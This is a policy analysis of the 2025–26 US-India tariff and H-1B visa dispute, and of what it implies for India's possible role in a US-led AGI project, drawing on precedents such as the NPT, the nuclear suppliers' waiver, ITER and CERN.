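In 2025 India and the United States fell out over issues with lower stakes than AGI. Washington charged extra duties of up to 50% on Indian goods for more than five months and imposed a $100,000 fee on a work visa that goes mostly to Indians. The dispute is the best recent evidence of how much strain the partnership can bear and how the United States treats a partner's access when the two disagree.

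### From a ceasefire to a 50% tariff

Trump and Modi launched trade talks on 13 February 2025, at the same meeting that produced TRUST, and aimed to finish a first agreement by the autumn. Relations between the two countries soured in May. In April, gunmen had killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two sides exchanged missiles and drones until 10 May, when Trump announced a ceasefire on social media. He later claimed he had obtained it by threatening to withhold trade, while India insisted that the two armies had arranged it directly. India has long refused outside mediation over Kashmir, and Trump's version made it look as if India had given in to a commercial threat.

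The trade talks also ran into trouble because India would not open its farm and dairy markets as far as Washington wanted. Financial Express' *India-US trade deal* (2026) traces five rounds of talks that ended in July without an agreement. Commerce minister Piyush Goyal said that month that India would not sign trade deals just to meet deadlines. On 7 August the United States raised its "reciprocal" tariff on covered Indian goods to 25%. That rate combined the 10% baseline in force since April with an additional 15% for India, according to Thompson Hine's *President Trump Lowers IEEPA Based Tariffs on India* (2026).

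The US added a second 25% tariff on 27 August to penalize India for buying Russian oil. An American importer of Indian shirts worth $100 then owed $50 in new duties, on top of the normal customs charge. China also bought large amounts of Russian oil but faced no such penalty. *Addressing Threats to the United States*, Trump's order, let him ease the duty if India took significant steps on Russia and came to "align sufficiently with the United States on national security, foreign policy, and economic matters", so ending the oil purchases alone might not have been enough.

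Four days after the second duty took effect, Modi was in Tianjin for a summit with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, on his first visit to China in seven years. India and China had been repairing relations since a border agreement in October 2024, although the timing made the visit look like a response to Washington. The Quad summit that India was due to host in 2025 never took place.

On 19 September Trump announced a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visa petitions. Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026) puts Indians' share of the visas at 71%. The fee took effect two days after the announcement and applied mainly to people hired from abroad. An Indian finishing a doctorate in California could still move to a work visa without the fee, but a laboratory bringing over an engineer from Bangalore had to pay it.

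### The February 2026 framework

The two governments began to repair relations on 6 February 2026, when they announced a framework for an interim trade agreement. The White House's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026) set the reciprocal tariff rate at 18%. India agreed to reduce or remove its tariffs on American industrial goods and many farm products, though not on dairy, and said it intended to buy $500 billion of American goods over five years, including aircraft, energy and technology. Both countries also promised to trade more GPUs. If either country changed its agreed tariffs, the other could modify its own commitments.

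A separate order, the White House's *Modifying Duties to Address Threats to the United States* (2026), ended the oil duty the next day. Trump justified this by citing India's commitment to stop importing Russian oil, its plans to buy American energy and the ten-year defence framework of October 2025. The joint statement does not mention Russian oil, so the evidence for that commitment is the American account. In the order, Trump directed the commerce secretary to watch for renewed purchases and other officials to advise whether to bring the duty back.

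Two weeks later the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind these tariffs did not allow the president to impose them. The administration had to rescind them on 24 February, according to White & Case's *USTR initiates Section 301 investigations of 16 US trade partners* (2026). The ruling also removed the legal basis for the 18% rate, for which the joint statement had never given a start date. Because the agreement was still unsigned, India had not yet cut its own tariffs in exchange for the relief it had negotiated.

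The administration replaced its tariffs with new ones under other laws. It first put a temporary 10% surcharge on imports from most countries. When the surcharge expired in July, the administration imposed a 10% duty on Indian goods under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which covers unfair foreign trade practices. It said India did not do enough to ban imports made with forced labour. India's commerce ministry calculated that about 55% of the country's exports to the United States would face this duty.

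### Where the disputes stand in December 2026

The trade agreement remains unsigned. In June the US ambassador said that only the "last 1%" was left, according to India TV News' *Sergio Gor claims India-US trade deal nearing finish line* (2026). In October India's finance minister said the talks had reached a "plateau". According to ETV Bharat's *US Largely Puts Tariff Framework In Place, Says Goyal* (2026), Goyal complained on 3 December that India had redrafted the agreement two or three times because American law kept changing, though its own requests stayed the same. He called the troubles "a few hiccups". Indian officials hope to conclude the first part by the end of March 2027.

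On 25 November, after an investigation into excess manufacturing capacity, the US Trade Representative proposed tariffs of up to 25% on Indian goods, or 17% if India signs a trade agreement, according to Business Standard's *US proposes up to 25% tariff on India*. India denies having excess capacity. Most covered goods now face a 10% tariff, so India's rate would probably rise even if it signed, though by less than if it refused.

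Goyal argues that the rate itself matters less than the gap between India and its competitors. That gap would be small. India's proposed rate is one percentage point below the 18% proposed for Indonesia, Malaysia, Cambodia and Thailand, and three points below Vietnam's 20%. The Global Trade Research Initiative, a think tank in Delhi, wants India to reject the deal and answer the American complaints one industry at a time. The proposal is open for comment until 5 January, and hearings start on 25 January, according to Sambad English's *US proposes tariffs of up to 25% on imports from India* (2026).

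The visa fee is still being contested in court. In June a federal judge, Leo Sorokin, ruled against it in a case brought by 20 American states, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). The government appealed, and in September Trump extended the fee for another year. The Hindustan Times reports that the government cannot collect it during the appeal. Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee* (2026) predicts that officials will argue that the court's order does not cover the new proclamation. In August the administration proposed a fee of $103,265 that would apply to people already in the United States. This would matter far more for AI research, because it would reach Indian graduates of American universities.

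India still buys Russian oil. In February 2026, when Trump lifted the penalty, India was buying about 1.05 million barrels a day from Russia, according to UA.News' *India has cut back on Russian oil purchases* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The war in Iran then blocked the Strait of Hormuz, the route for most Gulf oil, and India turned to Russia to replace the lost supply. Its purchases passed 2 million barrels a day in March and reached a record 2.8 million in July.

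India's imports of Russian oil had fallen to about 1.65 million barrels a day by November. Business Standard's *India cuts Russian oil imports as refiners diversify crude oil sourcing* attributes the drop to high freight costs, smaller Russian discounts and the return of Gulf supplies. The data firm Kpler expects Indian refiners to buy more Russian oil if it gets cheap enough. Russia still supplies about 35% of India's crude imports.

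India is buying more Russian oil than when it reportedly promised to stop, and Washington has not brought back the penalty tariff. The Supreme Court's ruling closed the legal route Trump used to impose it in 2025. The 2026 sanctions law gives him another, but he has suspended its tariffs on buyers of Russian oil. He has probably held back partly because of the oil market. If India had stopped buying Russian oil during the Hormuz blockade, prices would have risen for everyone, including American drivers.

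### How much damage the dispute did

The damage to trade was smaller than one would expect from a 50% tariff. India's goods exports to the United States rose by 0.92% to $87.3 billion in the financial year that ended in March 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *India-US Conclude Three-Day Trade Deal Negotiations* (2026). Imports from the United States rose by almost 16%, which cut India's trade surplus from $40.9 billion to $34.4 billion.

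The annual total is a poor guide to the effect of the 50% rate, because the rate applied for less than half of that year and exporters had time to ship goods early. The oil penalty also exempted some large categories, including many medicines, and goods such as steel that already carried separate duties. Makers of clothes, shrimp and jewellery had no such exemption and probably lost much more than the total shows. Asianet Newsable's *Trade Deal With US Hinges On New Tariff Framework Says Rajesh Agrawal* (2026) reports that India's worldwide exports of goods and services grew by 16.66% in April–October 2026. The dispute therefore did not stop Indian companies from finding customers.

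The White House says that H-1B visa registrations by the largest IT outsourcing firms fell by 92% after the fee took effect, and that requests to process the visas abroad fell by nearly 97%. It presents these figures as proof of success. They cover all nationalities and include the effect of a December 2025 rule that favours higher-paid applicants in the visa lottery. But Indian firms are among the heaviest users of the visa, and most of its holders are Indian, so India must have accounted for much of the fall.

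Trust is harder to measure. The Takshashila Institution's *India Must Architect Sectoral Plurilateral Blocs to Overcome Geopolitical Coercion* calls the United States "volatile and transactional" towards India. It recommends that India form small groups of countries that exclude the great powers, including one with France, the UAE and Japan to build open AI systems, but also that India keep moving closer to the West for capital, markets and technology. This is expert opinion, and the public may be angrier about visas than think tanks are.

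### What stopped and what went on

| Outcome | What happened during the dispute |
|---|---|
| Stopped | A US trade delegation's visit planned for 25–29 August 2025; the 2025 Quad leaders' summit |
| Slowed | The trade agreement, due in autumn 2025; the roadmap for AI infrastructure, due by the end of 2025; India's entry into Pax Silica, ten weeks after its launch |
| Went on | An army exercise in Alaska in September; the ten-year defence framework in October; the Malabar naval exercise near Guam in November; an Indian order in November for 113 General Electric fighter engines |

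Indian officials denied reports in August 2025 that India had paused some purchases of American weapons. The engine order three months later supports the denial, though India needed those engines for aircraft it had already ordered and had no quick substitute.

The work that stopped in the summer of 2025 needed political leaders or trade negotiators to act, and neither side wanted to be seen giving way. Military exercises continued because the armies had already set dates and budgets and assigned troops. American companies also kept investing. In October 2025, with the 50% tariffs in force, Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in southern India.

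Indian engineers testing AGI models under a signed contract could probably keep working through a trade dispute over dairy. But national leaders would first have to approve the project, and later decide when to deploy the system and who gets it. Another dispute could delay those decisions.

### Whether joining Pax Silica shows resilience

On a more hopeful reading of the episode, India and the United States need each other against China, so they will always repair their relationship. India signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 20 February 2026, less than six months after the 50% tariff took effect and, by coincidence, on the day of the Supreme Court's ruling. AP's *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains* described the signing as a sign of warming ties after "a brief strain". India did not retaliate against the tariffs, which made the repair easier. The defence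 framework is even better evidence for this reading, because the two governments signed it while both duties were in force, when neither had to.

The terms India signed weaken the case. Pax Silica has no binding duties, so India gave up little by joining and could easily resume participation after another quarrel. The United States also gave up little to reconcile, since it kept an 18% tariff and took credit for India's promise on oil. Membership didn't stop Washington from proposing another round of tariffs ten days after India signed the San Francisco Declaration.

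Japan, South Korea and Singapore signed the same declaration as India and are on the same tariff list. Japan and South Korea are treaty allies, so an alliance would not have spared India from the tariffs, and the tariffs hardly prove that Washington trusts India less than its allies. Xavier expects a narrower partnership under Trump, in which Washington treats India more as a market for technology than as a partner in setting the rules.

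The partnership recovers, but recovery takes months. The garment exporters that survived could tolerate the delay. But a project close to AGI might make its most important decisions in those months, and a member shut out at that point might have no say in the terms.

### Keeping a quarrel out of a ten-year project

A project lasting a decade would run through at least two American presidential elections and two Indian general elections. During that time, an American president who wanted India to stop buying Russian oil could apply pressure without formally expelling India from the project, by delaying chip shipments, refusing visas for Indian staff or leaving Indian customers on an older model. Both sides would need protection, because India could respond by recalling its scientists, withholding health data, closing its market or cutting the power to any data centre it hosted.

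The first protection is the agreement's legal form. The February framework was a joint statement that explicitly let each side change its commitments if the other changed its tariffs. A treaty would be harder to leave quietly, but presidents have withdrawn the United States from treaties before. In 2026 India got more relief from American courts, which cancelled the emergency tariffs and blocked the visa fee, than from diplomacy. American businesses and states brought those cases, not India. India would therefore want Congress to write the members' rights into American law, and would want at least one American company or state to have a financial interest in suing if a president ignored them. Even then, a determined president can often find another statute, as the administration did for its new tariffs.

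A shared voting rule would help more against sudden pressure. Under Forethought's draft, the United States would normally need other founders' votes to strip India of its good standing, and the grounds for doing so don't include oil or tariffs. But Washington would still control chip exports and visas under its own laws, so the treaty would have to oblige it to approve both for project work, except after a proven breach of the project's own rules.

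Notice periods would give India time to adapt. The oil duty took effect 21 days after Trump signed it, and the visa fee two days after he announced it. Even the 90 days' notice in GSOMIA, the secrecy agreement, would be far too short to replace a supplier of AI models or build a data centre. Two years would be more realistic. But a departing member could use a long notice period to copy secrets. So the project could give two years' notice before ending access to chips and finished models, but keep the right to suspend access to the weights and the laboratory immediately.

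Escrow means giving something to a neutral party that releases it only under agreed conditions. Software buyers sometimes use it to get a program's source code if the seller goes bankrupt. India could ask an institution in, say, Switzerland to hold an encrypted copy of a model and hand over the key if an arbitrator found that the United States had wrongly cut India off. American security officials would strongly oppose this, because a single ruling could give the weights to a country then in a dispute with Washington. An escrow account for money would be much easier to agree on. India could pay for its stake in instalments, and the neutral party would pass each one on only after the project had delivered the chips and access due that year. If India had committed $10 billion over ten years and was cut off in the third, the project would not receive most of the money.

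Hosting rights would give India more physical protection against a cut-off. Turkey's F-35s never left the United States, so Washington could keep them. Chips in an Indian data centre would stay in India even if relations broke down. They would be of limited use if the model on them needed daily authorisation from an American server, so India would also need the right to keep running the last model it had received. The project could limit that right to an older model whose theft would do less harm. Indian hospitals and government offices could use it for a year or two while India looked for another supplier.

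## Whether India would accept a junior place

Legal protections would help India only if it joined, and under the most detailed design it would join at a lower rank than Britain, Germany or Japan. Nobody has offered India such a place, but it has responded to many offers to join other international regimes and joint projects. The table lists eight of those offers.

| Case | Rank offered to India | Main duties | What India did |
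|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | non-nuclear state, permanently | never build a bomb; accept inspections | refused |
| US nuclear deal and suppliers' waiver, 2005–08 | outsider with an exemption | open civilian plants to inspectors; control exports | accepted |
| ITER fusion project, 2005 | full member | pay 9.1% of construction costs | joined |
| Three export-control regimes, 2016–18 | full member, long after the founders | control exports of missiles and other sensitive goods | joined |
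| CERN physics laboratory, 2017 | associate member without a vote | pay a reduced contribution | joined |
| Fifth-generation fighter with Russia, 2007–18 | partner in a Russian design | share development costs | withdrew |
| Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), 2012–19 | full member | cut tariffs, including on Chinese goods | withdrew before signing |
| Artemis Accords on space exploration, 2023 | ordinary signatory | follow non-binding principles | signed |

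### The refusal of the NPT

Under the NPT, only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. China had tested its first bomb in 1964, so it qualified, although it had stayed away from the negotiations. India could join only by promising never to build a bomb. In June 1968 the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, and India was one of 21 countries that abstained.

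After its 1998 nuclear tests, the Indian government gave Parliament a paper, *Evolution of India's Nuclear Policy*, that objected to an "arbitrary division between nuclear haves and have nots". The paper also recalled that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had warned Parliament in 1968 that staying out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty might cost India foreign aid. India stayed out anyway, only a year or two after a drought had left it dependent on American grain.

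Files from 1968 suggest that discrimination was not the main reason India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kumar (2020), in *NPT@50*, examined three official notes from that April. In one, the disarmament negotiator M.A. Husain advised against proposing amendments, because that might imply India would sign if it got them, and against dwelling on the Chinese threat, since the nuclear powers might respond with security guarantees. A committee of senior civil servants then told the delegation to vote for stronger disarmament clauses but say that even these did not go far enough.

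Kumar concludes that India wanted to keep the option of building a bomb, and that it decided this before the superpowers presented their joint draft in March. The notes are stronger evidence for the motive than for the date, since all three were written after the draft appeared.

If Indian diplomats behaved the same way over AGI, American negotiators could not take a complaint about India's rank at face value. Raising the rank might not persuade India to sign if Delhi had decided it needed the technology the agreement would forbid. If Delhi wanted to join, its diplomats could probably describe a lower rank in terms Indian voters would accept.

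India's refusal of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 supports the same conclusion, because the treaty banned test explosions for every member alike. Even equal rules can stop a less advanced country from catching up. The 1998 paper says that signing would have limited India's nuclear potential "at an unacceptably low level". After its five tests in May 1998, India announced a voluntary moratorium on testing and said that this met the treaty's basic obligation. It thus accepted in practice a limit that it would not accept by treaty, but only once it had the capability.

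### An exception without a seat

India's nuclear programme spent three decades largely cut off from foreign suppliers. In the White House's *Joint Statement Between President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (18 July 2005), Bush agreed that India should have the same benefits as other states with advanced nuclear technology, and Singh accepted the same responsibilities. The statement called India "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology" without saying whether Washington recognised it as a nuclear-weapon state.

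Eleven days later, Prime Minister Manmohan Singh told Parliament that "India will never accept discrimination" (*Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh in Parliament on his Visit*, 2005). He said India would take each step only if the United States took its own, and would keep complete control of its weapons programme.

The final terms were less equal than his speech had suggested. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate nuclear export rules, changed those rules for India on 6 September 2008. *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) allowed members to sell India nuclear fuel and equipment for civilian plants under international inspection. India had promised, among other things, to follow the group's export guidelines and continue its moratorium on nuclear testing.

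India had in effect agreed to follow the group's guidelines without getting a seat or a vote. The chairman would consult India about changes to the guidelines, and the members would tell one another which sales to India they had approved. The most sensitive technology remained under stricter rules.

Singh could defend the nuclear deal with the United States because India chose which plants to open to inspectors. It put 14 of its 22 power reactors on the civilian list and kept the rest, along with its weapons facilities, closed. Even so, the communist parties backing his government withdrew their support over the deal in July 2008, and he had to win a confidence vote to stay in office.

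India applied for full membership of the group in 2016, and China has opposed it on the ground that India has not signed the NPT. Three similar regimes admitted India between June 2016 and January 2018: the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological exports. China belongs to none of them, so it could not object. India joined under rules that others had written and benefited, because Russia could then help extend the range of the BrahMos missile. China would have less power to keep India out of Forethought's project, where excluding a willing buyer would take two thirds of the votes.

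### Paying members and late signatories

India's participation in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, shows that it will pay for a minority share in a very expensive project. Singh told Bush in July 2005 that India wanted to join as a full partner. The existing partners accepted India unanimously on 6 December, less than five months later, according to CORDIS's *India welcomed as seventh ITER partner*.

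Europe pays 45.6% of ITER's construction costs. India, China, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States each pay 9.1%, according to the ITER Organization's *ITER Members*. About nine tenths of the contributions come as finished parts and buildings instead of cash, so most of India's money goes to Indian companies. By the end of 2024 India had signed all 14 agreements covering its parts, the ITER Organization (2025) reports. Each member gets all the scientific results and intellectual property, whatever it paid.

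Each ITER member, including India, can send up to four representatives to the project's council. On most issues the council seeks consensus and, failing that, votes in proportion to members' contributions, according to the clause reprinted in Law Insider's *Common use of Council Clause in Contracts*. India therefore doesn't insist on one vote per country. But its contribution is the same size as America's, which would not be true of any US-led AGI project. ITER also reflects poorly on shared control, since in 2024 its managers delayed the start of research to 2034.

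India has been an associate member of CERN since January 2017. It pays less than a full member and has no vote in the council, but its scientists can apply for staff posts and its companies can bid for contracts. Pakistan had held the same rank since 2015. CERN had already opened full membership to countries outside Europe, so India took the cheaper associate rank and could apply for full membership later, whereas the NPT offered it no way to move up from a junior rank.

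The Artemis Accords are American-led principles for exploring the Moon and beyond. India signed in June 2023, nearly three years after the eight founding countries, and so had no part in writing them. The accords did not require the country to give up anything, and India is still preparing to launch its own astronauts and build its own space station.

India has also left arrangements that gave it good standing. It would have been an equal member of RCEP, an Asian trade pact, but Modi withdrew in November 2019 after seven years of talks. His government feared that cheap Chinese goods and imported milk would hurt Indian producers. In 2018 India left the fighter project with Russia after paying about $295 million towards the early design. The Indian air force had doubts about the aircraft's stealth and engines, and the two countries had argued over costs and how much of the technology India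 would receive.

### What India protects

The duties an arrangement imposes predict whether India will accept it better than the rank it offers. India accepted a place without a vote at CERN and an exemption without a seat from the nuclear suppliers, but left a trade pact that offered it equality. In every arrangement it accepted, India kept a national programme, including its weapons reactors, fusion experiments and rockets. It refused the NPT, which would have permanently barred it from having a weapons programme.

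India will accept strict obligations that do not affect such programmes. Bhandari points out that India's February 2026 trade framework with Washington commits both sides to establishing rules of origin, which determine where a product counts as made, whereas other countries' deals only mention a right to do so. Bhandari expects this to help India look trustworthy.

Eight cases are a small sample, and they span six decades in which India grew much richer. The governments also chose for different reasons. Singh wanted fuel for power stations, and Modi had to answer to dairy farmers.

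### A training ban with a minor vote

The paid place in Forethought's design would give India a minor vote, which it has accepted elsewhere. India would also have to promise not to train models above 10^27 FLOP without the project's approval, which resembles the promise it refused in 1968.

There are good reasons to think India would accept this time. The limit would bind American companies too, whereas the NPT let the five recognised powers keep their bombs. India would also receive profits and chips. And the limit is far above what India uses now. According to Sundeep Waslekar's *India's AI Gambit*, a cap of 10^28 FLOP would be 100,000 times what India's language models used in 2025. Forethought's limit is a tenth of that cap, so it would leave Indian developers room to increase their compute 10,000-fold.

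The IndiaAI Mission's statement that India is not in the AGI race is weak evidence of whether the government would sign away the right to enter it. India was not officially building a bomb in 1968 either, when it refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its refusal kept that option open, and it first tested a device six years later.

India would also have reason to distrust a limit described as temporary. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it without an end date. The 1998 paper criticizes that extension. Forethought's draft treaty is also meant to be interim.

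India's answer would depend heavily on China. If China joined and accepted the same inspections, India would lose its best argument for keeping the option of building its own system. If China stayed out, India would be promising to stop training its own models while its main rival continued. The project's defenders could reply that India could buy the use of the project's models instead, but India has turned down a similar offer before. During the NPT talks, according to Kumar, the United States proposed to sell countries without the bomb the technology or services for peaceful nuclear explosions, and India called such proposals "atomic apartheid".

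India also asked the nuclear powers for security guarantees at the time, but the 1998 paper says the powers felt unable to give any. Kumar's files show that by April 1968 some officials no longer wanted them. A promise of access to AGI would likewise have to be reliable enough to replace a national programme, and after the tariffs of 2025 few Indian officials would rely on an American president's word for that.

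India would probably accept a minor vote but refuse a permanent ban. It might accept a ban that also bound China, set a limit that rose as chips improved, and expired unless India agreed to renew it. It would be even more likely to announce the same limit as its own policy, as it did with nuclear testing, because a later government could reverse a policy without breaking a treaty.

### Five positions in the Indian debate

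Officials who signed Pax Silica argue for joining early. S. Krishnan, who signed for India, called the move "resilient collaboration", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Plugs Into Pax Silica as AI Supply Chains Realign*. Convergence Now's *AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that he said at the same event that India's strategy depends on working with partners who share its values and long-term goals. An expert quoted in Arab News' *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI* said membership would let Delhi help shape the global AI order.

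The NPT supports the argument for joining early, because India missed the treaty's cut-off date, which permanently fixed its rank under the treaty. But India joined Pax Silica after others had written the declaration. Whether India has any influence over the coalition will only become clear once the working groups start.

Singh's 2005 formula, the same duties for the same benefits, is the classic statement of the view that India should join only as an equal. Indian diplomats still apply it to nuclear weapons. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN says there is "no question" of joining the NPT as a non-nuclear state. Ganesh Ramakrishnan of BharatGen, who wants India to control the data, design and training of its models, takes a similar view of AI. The view's weakness is that Singh himself settled for less and was probably right to, because the waiver gave India access to foreign uranium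 it would not otherwise have had.

The Takshashila Institution would rather India build AI with middle powers. Its proposed AI bloc would combine French research and open models, Emirati money, Japanese chip manufacturing, and Indian engineers and customers. The four countries would pay jointly for computing power. They would also develop open alternatives to CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers use to program its chips, and to the mostly American tools for designing chips. Takshashila wants the group to stay small until its members trust one another's courts and regulators.

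This plan would give India the status of a founder, but India's partners in it are closely tied to the United States. G42 and Core42, the Emirati companies best placed to pay for the computing, get their chips on special terms from Washington. Japan depends on Washington for its defence. The bloc might work well for software and shared computing but never train a model that could compete with the American ones.

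Waslekar, who heads the think tank Strategic Foresight Group, wants India to press for a global agreement. He calls his training cap an inverse NPT, because it would restrain a few very large companies instead of most of the world's countries. It would last ten years at first, with reviews every five. A neutral laboratory modelled on ITER would do advanced research, and India, Brazil and South Africa would host regional training centres. The plan fits India's call for a "global and non-discriminatory" framework for nuclear disarmament (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025).

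Waslekar expected in 2025 that Washington might be more receptive than people thought, because governments don't want a few corporations to hold too much power. The Trump administration has since said that it totally rejects global governance of AI. It did endorse the Delhi declaration, which Brookings reads as a sign that the administration may support voluntary cooperation, but a cap on the largest American companies would not be voluntary.

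The remaining choice is to stay out and buy access, which is close to what India does now. American officials encouraged this approach at the Delhi summit. Kratsios told governments that they could buy the best available technology while their own "national champions" developed alternatives, and denied that the United States wanted to lock customers in. He announced a National Champions Initiative to include companies from partner countries in American export packages.

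Kratsios also criticised the Biden administration's chip rule for placing India in "a supposed second tier". That remark would make it awkward for an American official to later offer India a non-founding place in an AGI project. His advice that countries should avoid international efforts that sacrifice "national self-determination" would also be awkward, because a training limit would sacrifice some of it.

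If India relied only on buying AI, it would find it hard to avoid what Bhandari calls "crippling dependence" on the United States, because a ministry that ran on an American model would need a second supplier ready before a dispute began. Neither Krishnan's "resilient collaboration" nor Kratsios's "strategic autonomy" specifies who could switch the system off.

### Four offers and India's probable answers

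Nobody has made India any of the four offers below. What India would gain and give up under each offer follows Forethought's draft where the draft has a rule, and India's answers are inferences from its record.

| Offer | What India would gain | What it would give up | Probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder's seat | a piece of the encrypted weights, a kill switch and a say in major decisions | training above the limit; freedom to criticise the limit | yes, after long bargaining |
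| Paid minority stake | profits, the right to buy chips and perhaps a board seat | money; training above the limit | yes to the stake, no to a permanent limit |
| Host and evaluator without a vote | data centres, early access for its testers and experience of guarding secrets | land, power and some control over the sites | yes, under a more flattering name |
| Benefits without membership | free equity and paid use of some models | training above the limit while it wants the benefits | yes, probably without signing anything |

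India would find it hard to refuse a founder's seat, but that seat would also be the hardest to obtain, given the doubts about Russian equipment and the Pannun case. As a founder, India would have to help enforce the training limit on other developing countries. It accepted a similar role to get the nuclear waiver, when it promised not to transfer enrichment and reprocessing technology to states that lacked it. India would probably insist that founding the project did not oblige it to defend other members or scrap its S-400s.

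Whether India would buy a stake would depend largely on the price. If a 1% stake cost $10 billion, that would be about eight times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget, and a finance minister would have to explain why the money was not going to Indian laboratories. Under the bridge-power memo's much lower cost forecast, 1% would cost roughly $400 million, which would be easy to approve.

India would probably respond with terms borrowed from ITER and the nuclear deal. It would offer to contribute mostly through work by Indian companies, ask for all the research results, and accept each new duty only after the project had delivered what it owed. The project could agree to in-kind contributions and staged duties, but sharing all the research results would defeat its purpose of keeping the most dangerous knowledge among a few people.

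India would probably agree most quickly to the offer to host and evaluate, particularly if it came without a training limit. It already accepts a place without a vote at CERN, and CERT-In already tests Anthropic's Mythos without holding its weights. The arrangement's name would need some care, as the names of India's defence agreements with the United States did. Delhi would also ask for a written route to paid membership. Without one, the opposition could fairly say that India was supplying electricity and water for a foreign project in which it had no say.

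India might be most comfortable with an offer of benefits without membership. A country in good standing receives free equity, and India could qualify by announcing that it has no plans for a training run above the limit. Many in Delhi would see this as getting something for nothing.

Verification would be the difficulty. In the 2005 nuclear deal, India opened its civilian reactors to inspectors but kept its weapons sites closed, and the suppliers tolerated this because India already had the bomb. An AGI project meant to prevent a rival system could not allow closed sites, because a single uninspected data centre could hold the forbidden training run. India would have to declare every large cluster, including military ones, and judging by the nuclear deal, it would probably refuse to open those to inspectors. The project might settle for checks on chip purchases and electricity use, which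 would reveal a very large training run without inspectors entering the sites.

India could combine the last two offers by hosting and testing models, collecting the free equity, and postponing any decision on whether to buy a stake. This would suit a government that prefers to keep its options open. But the project would sell its equity in stages. If the project were succeeding, each stage would probably cost more than the one before, until there was no equity left to buy.
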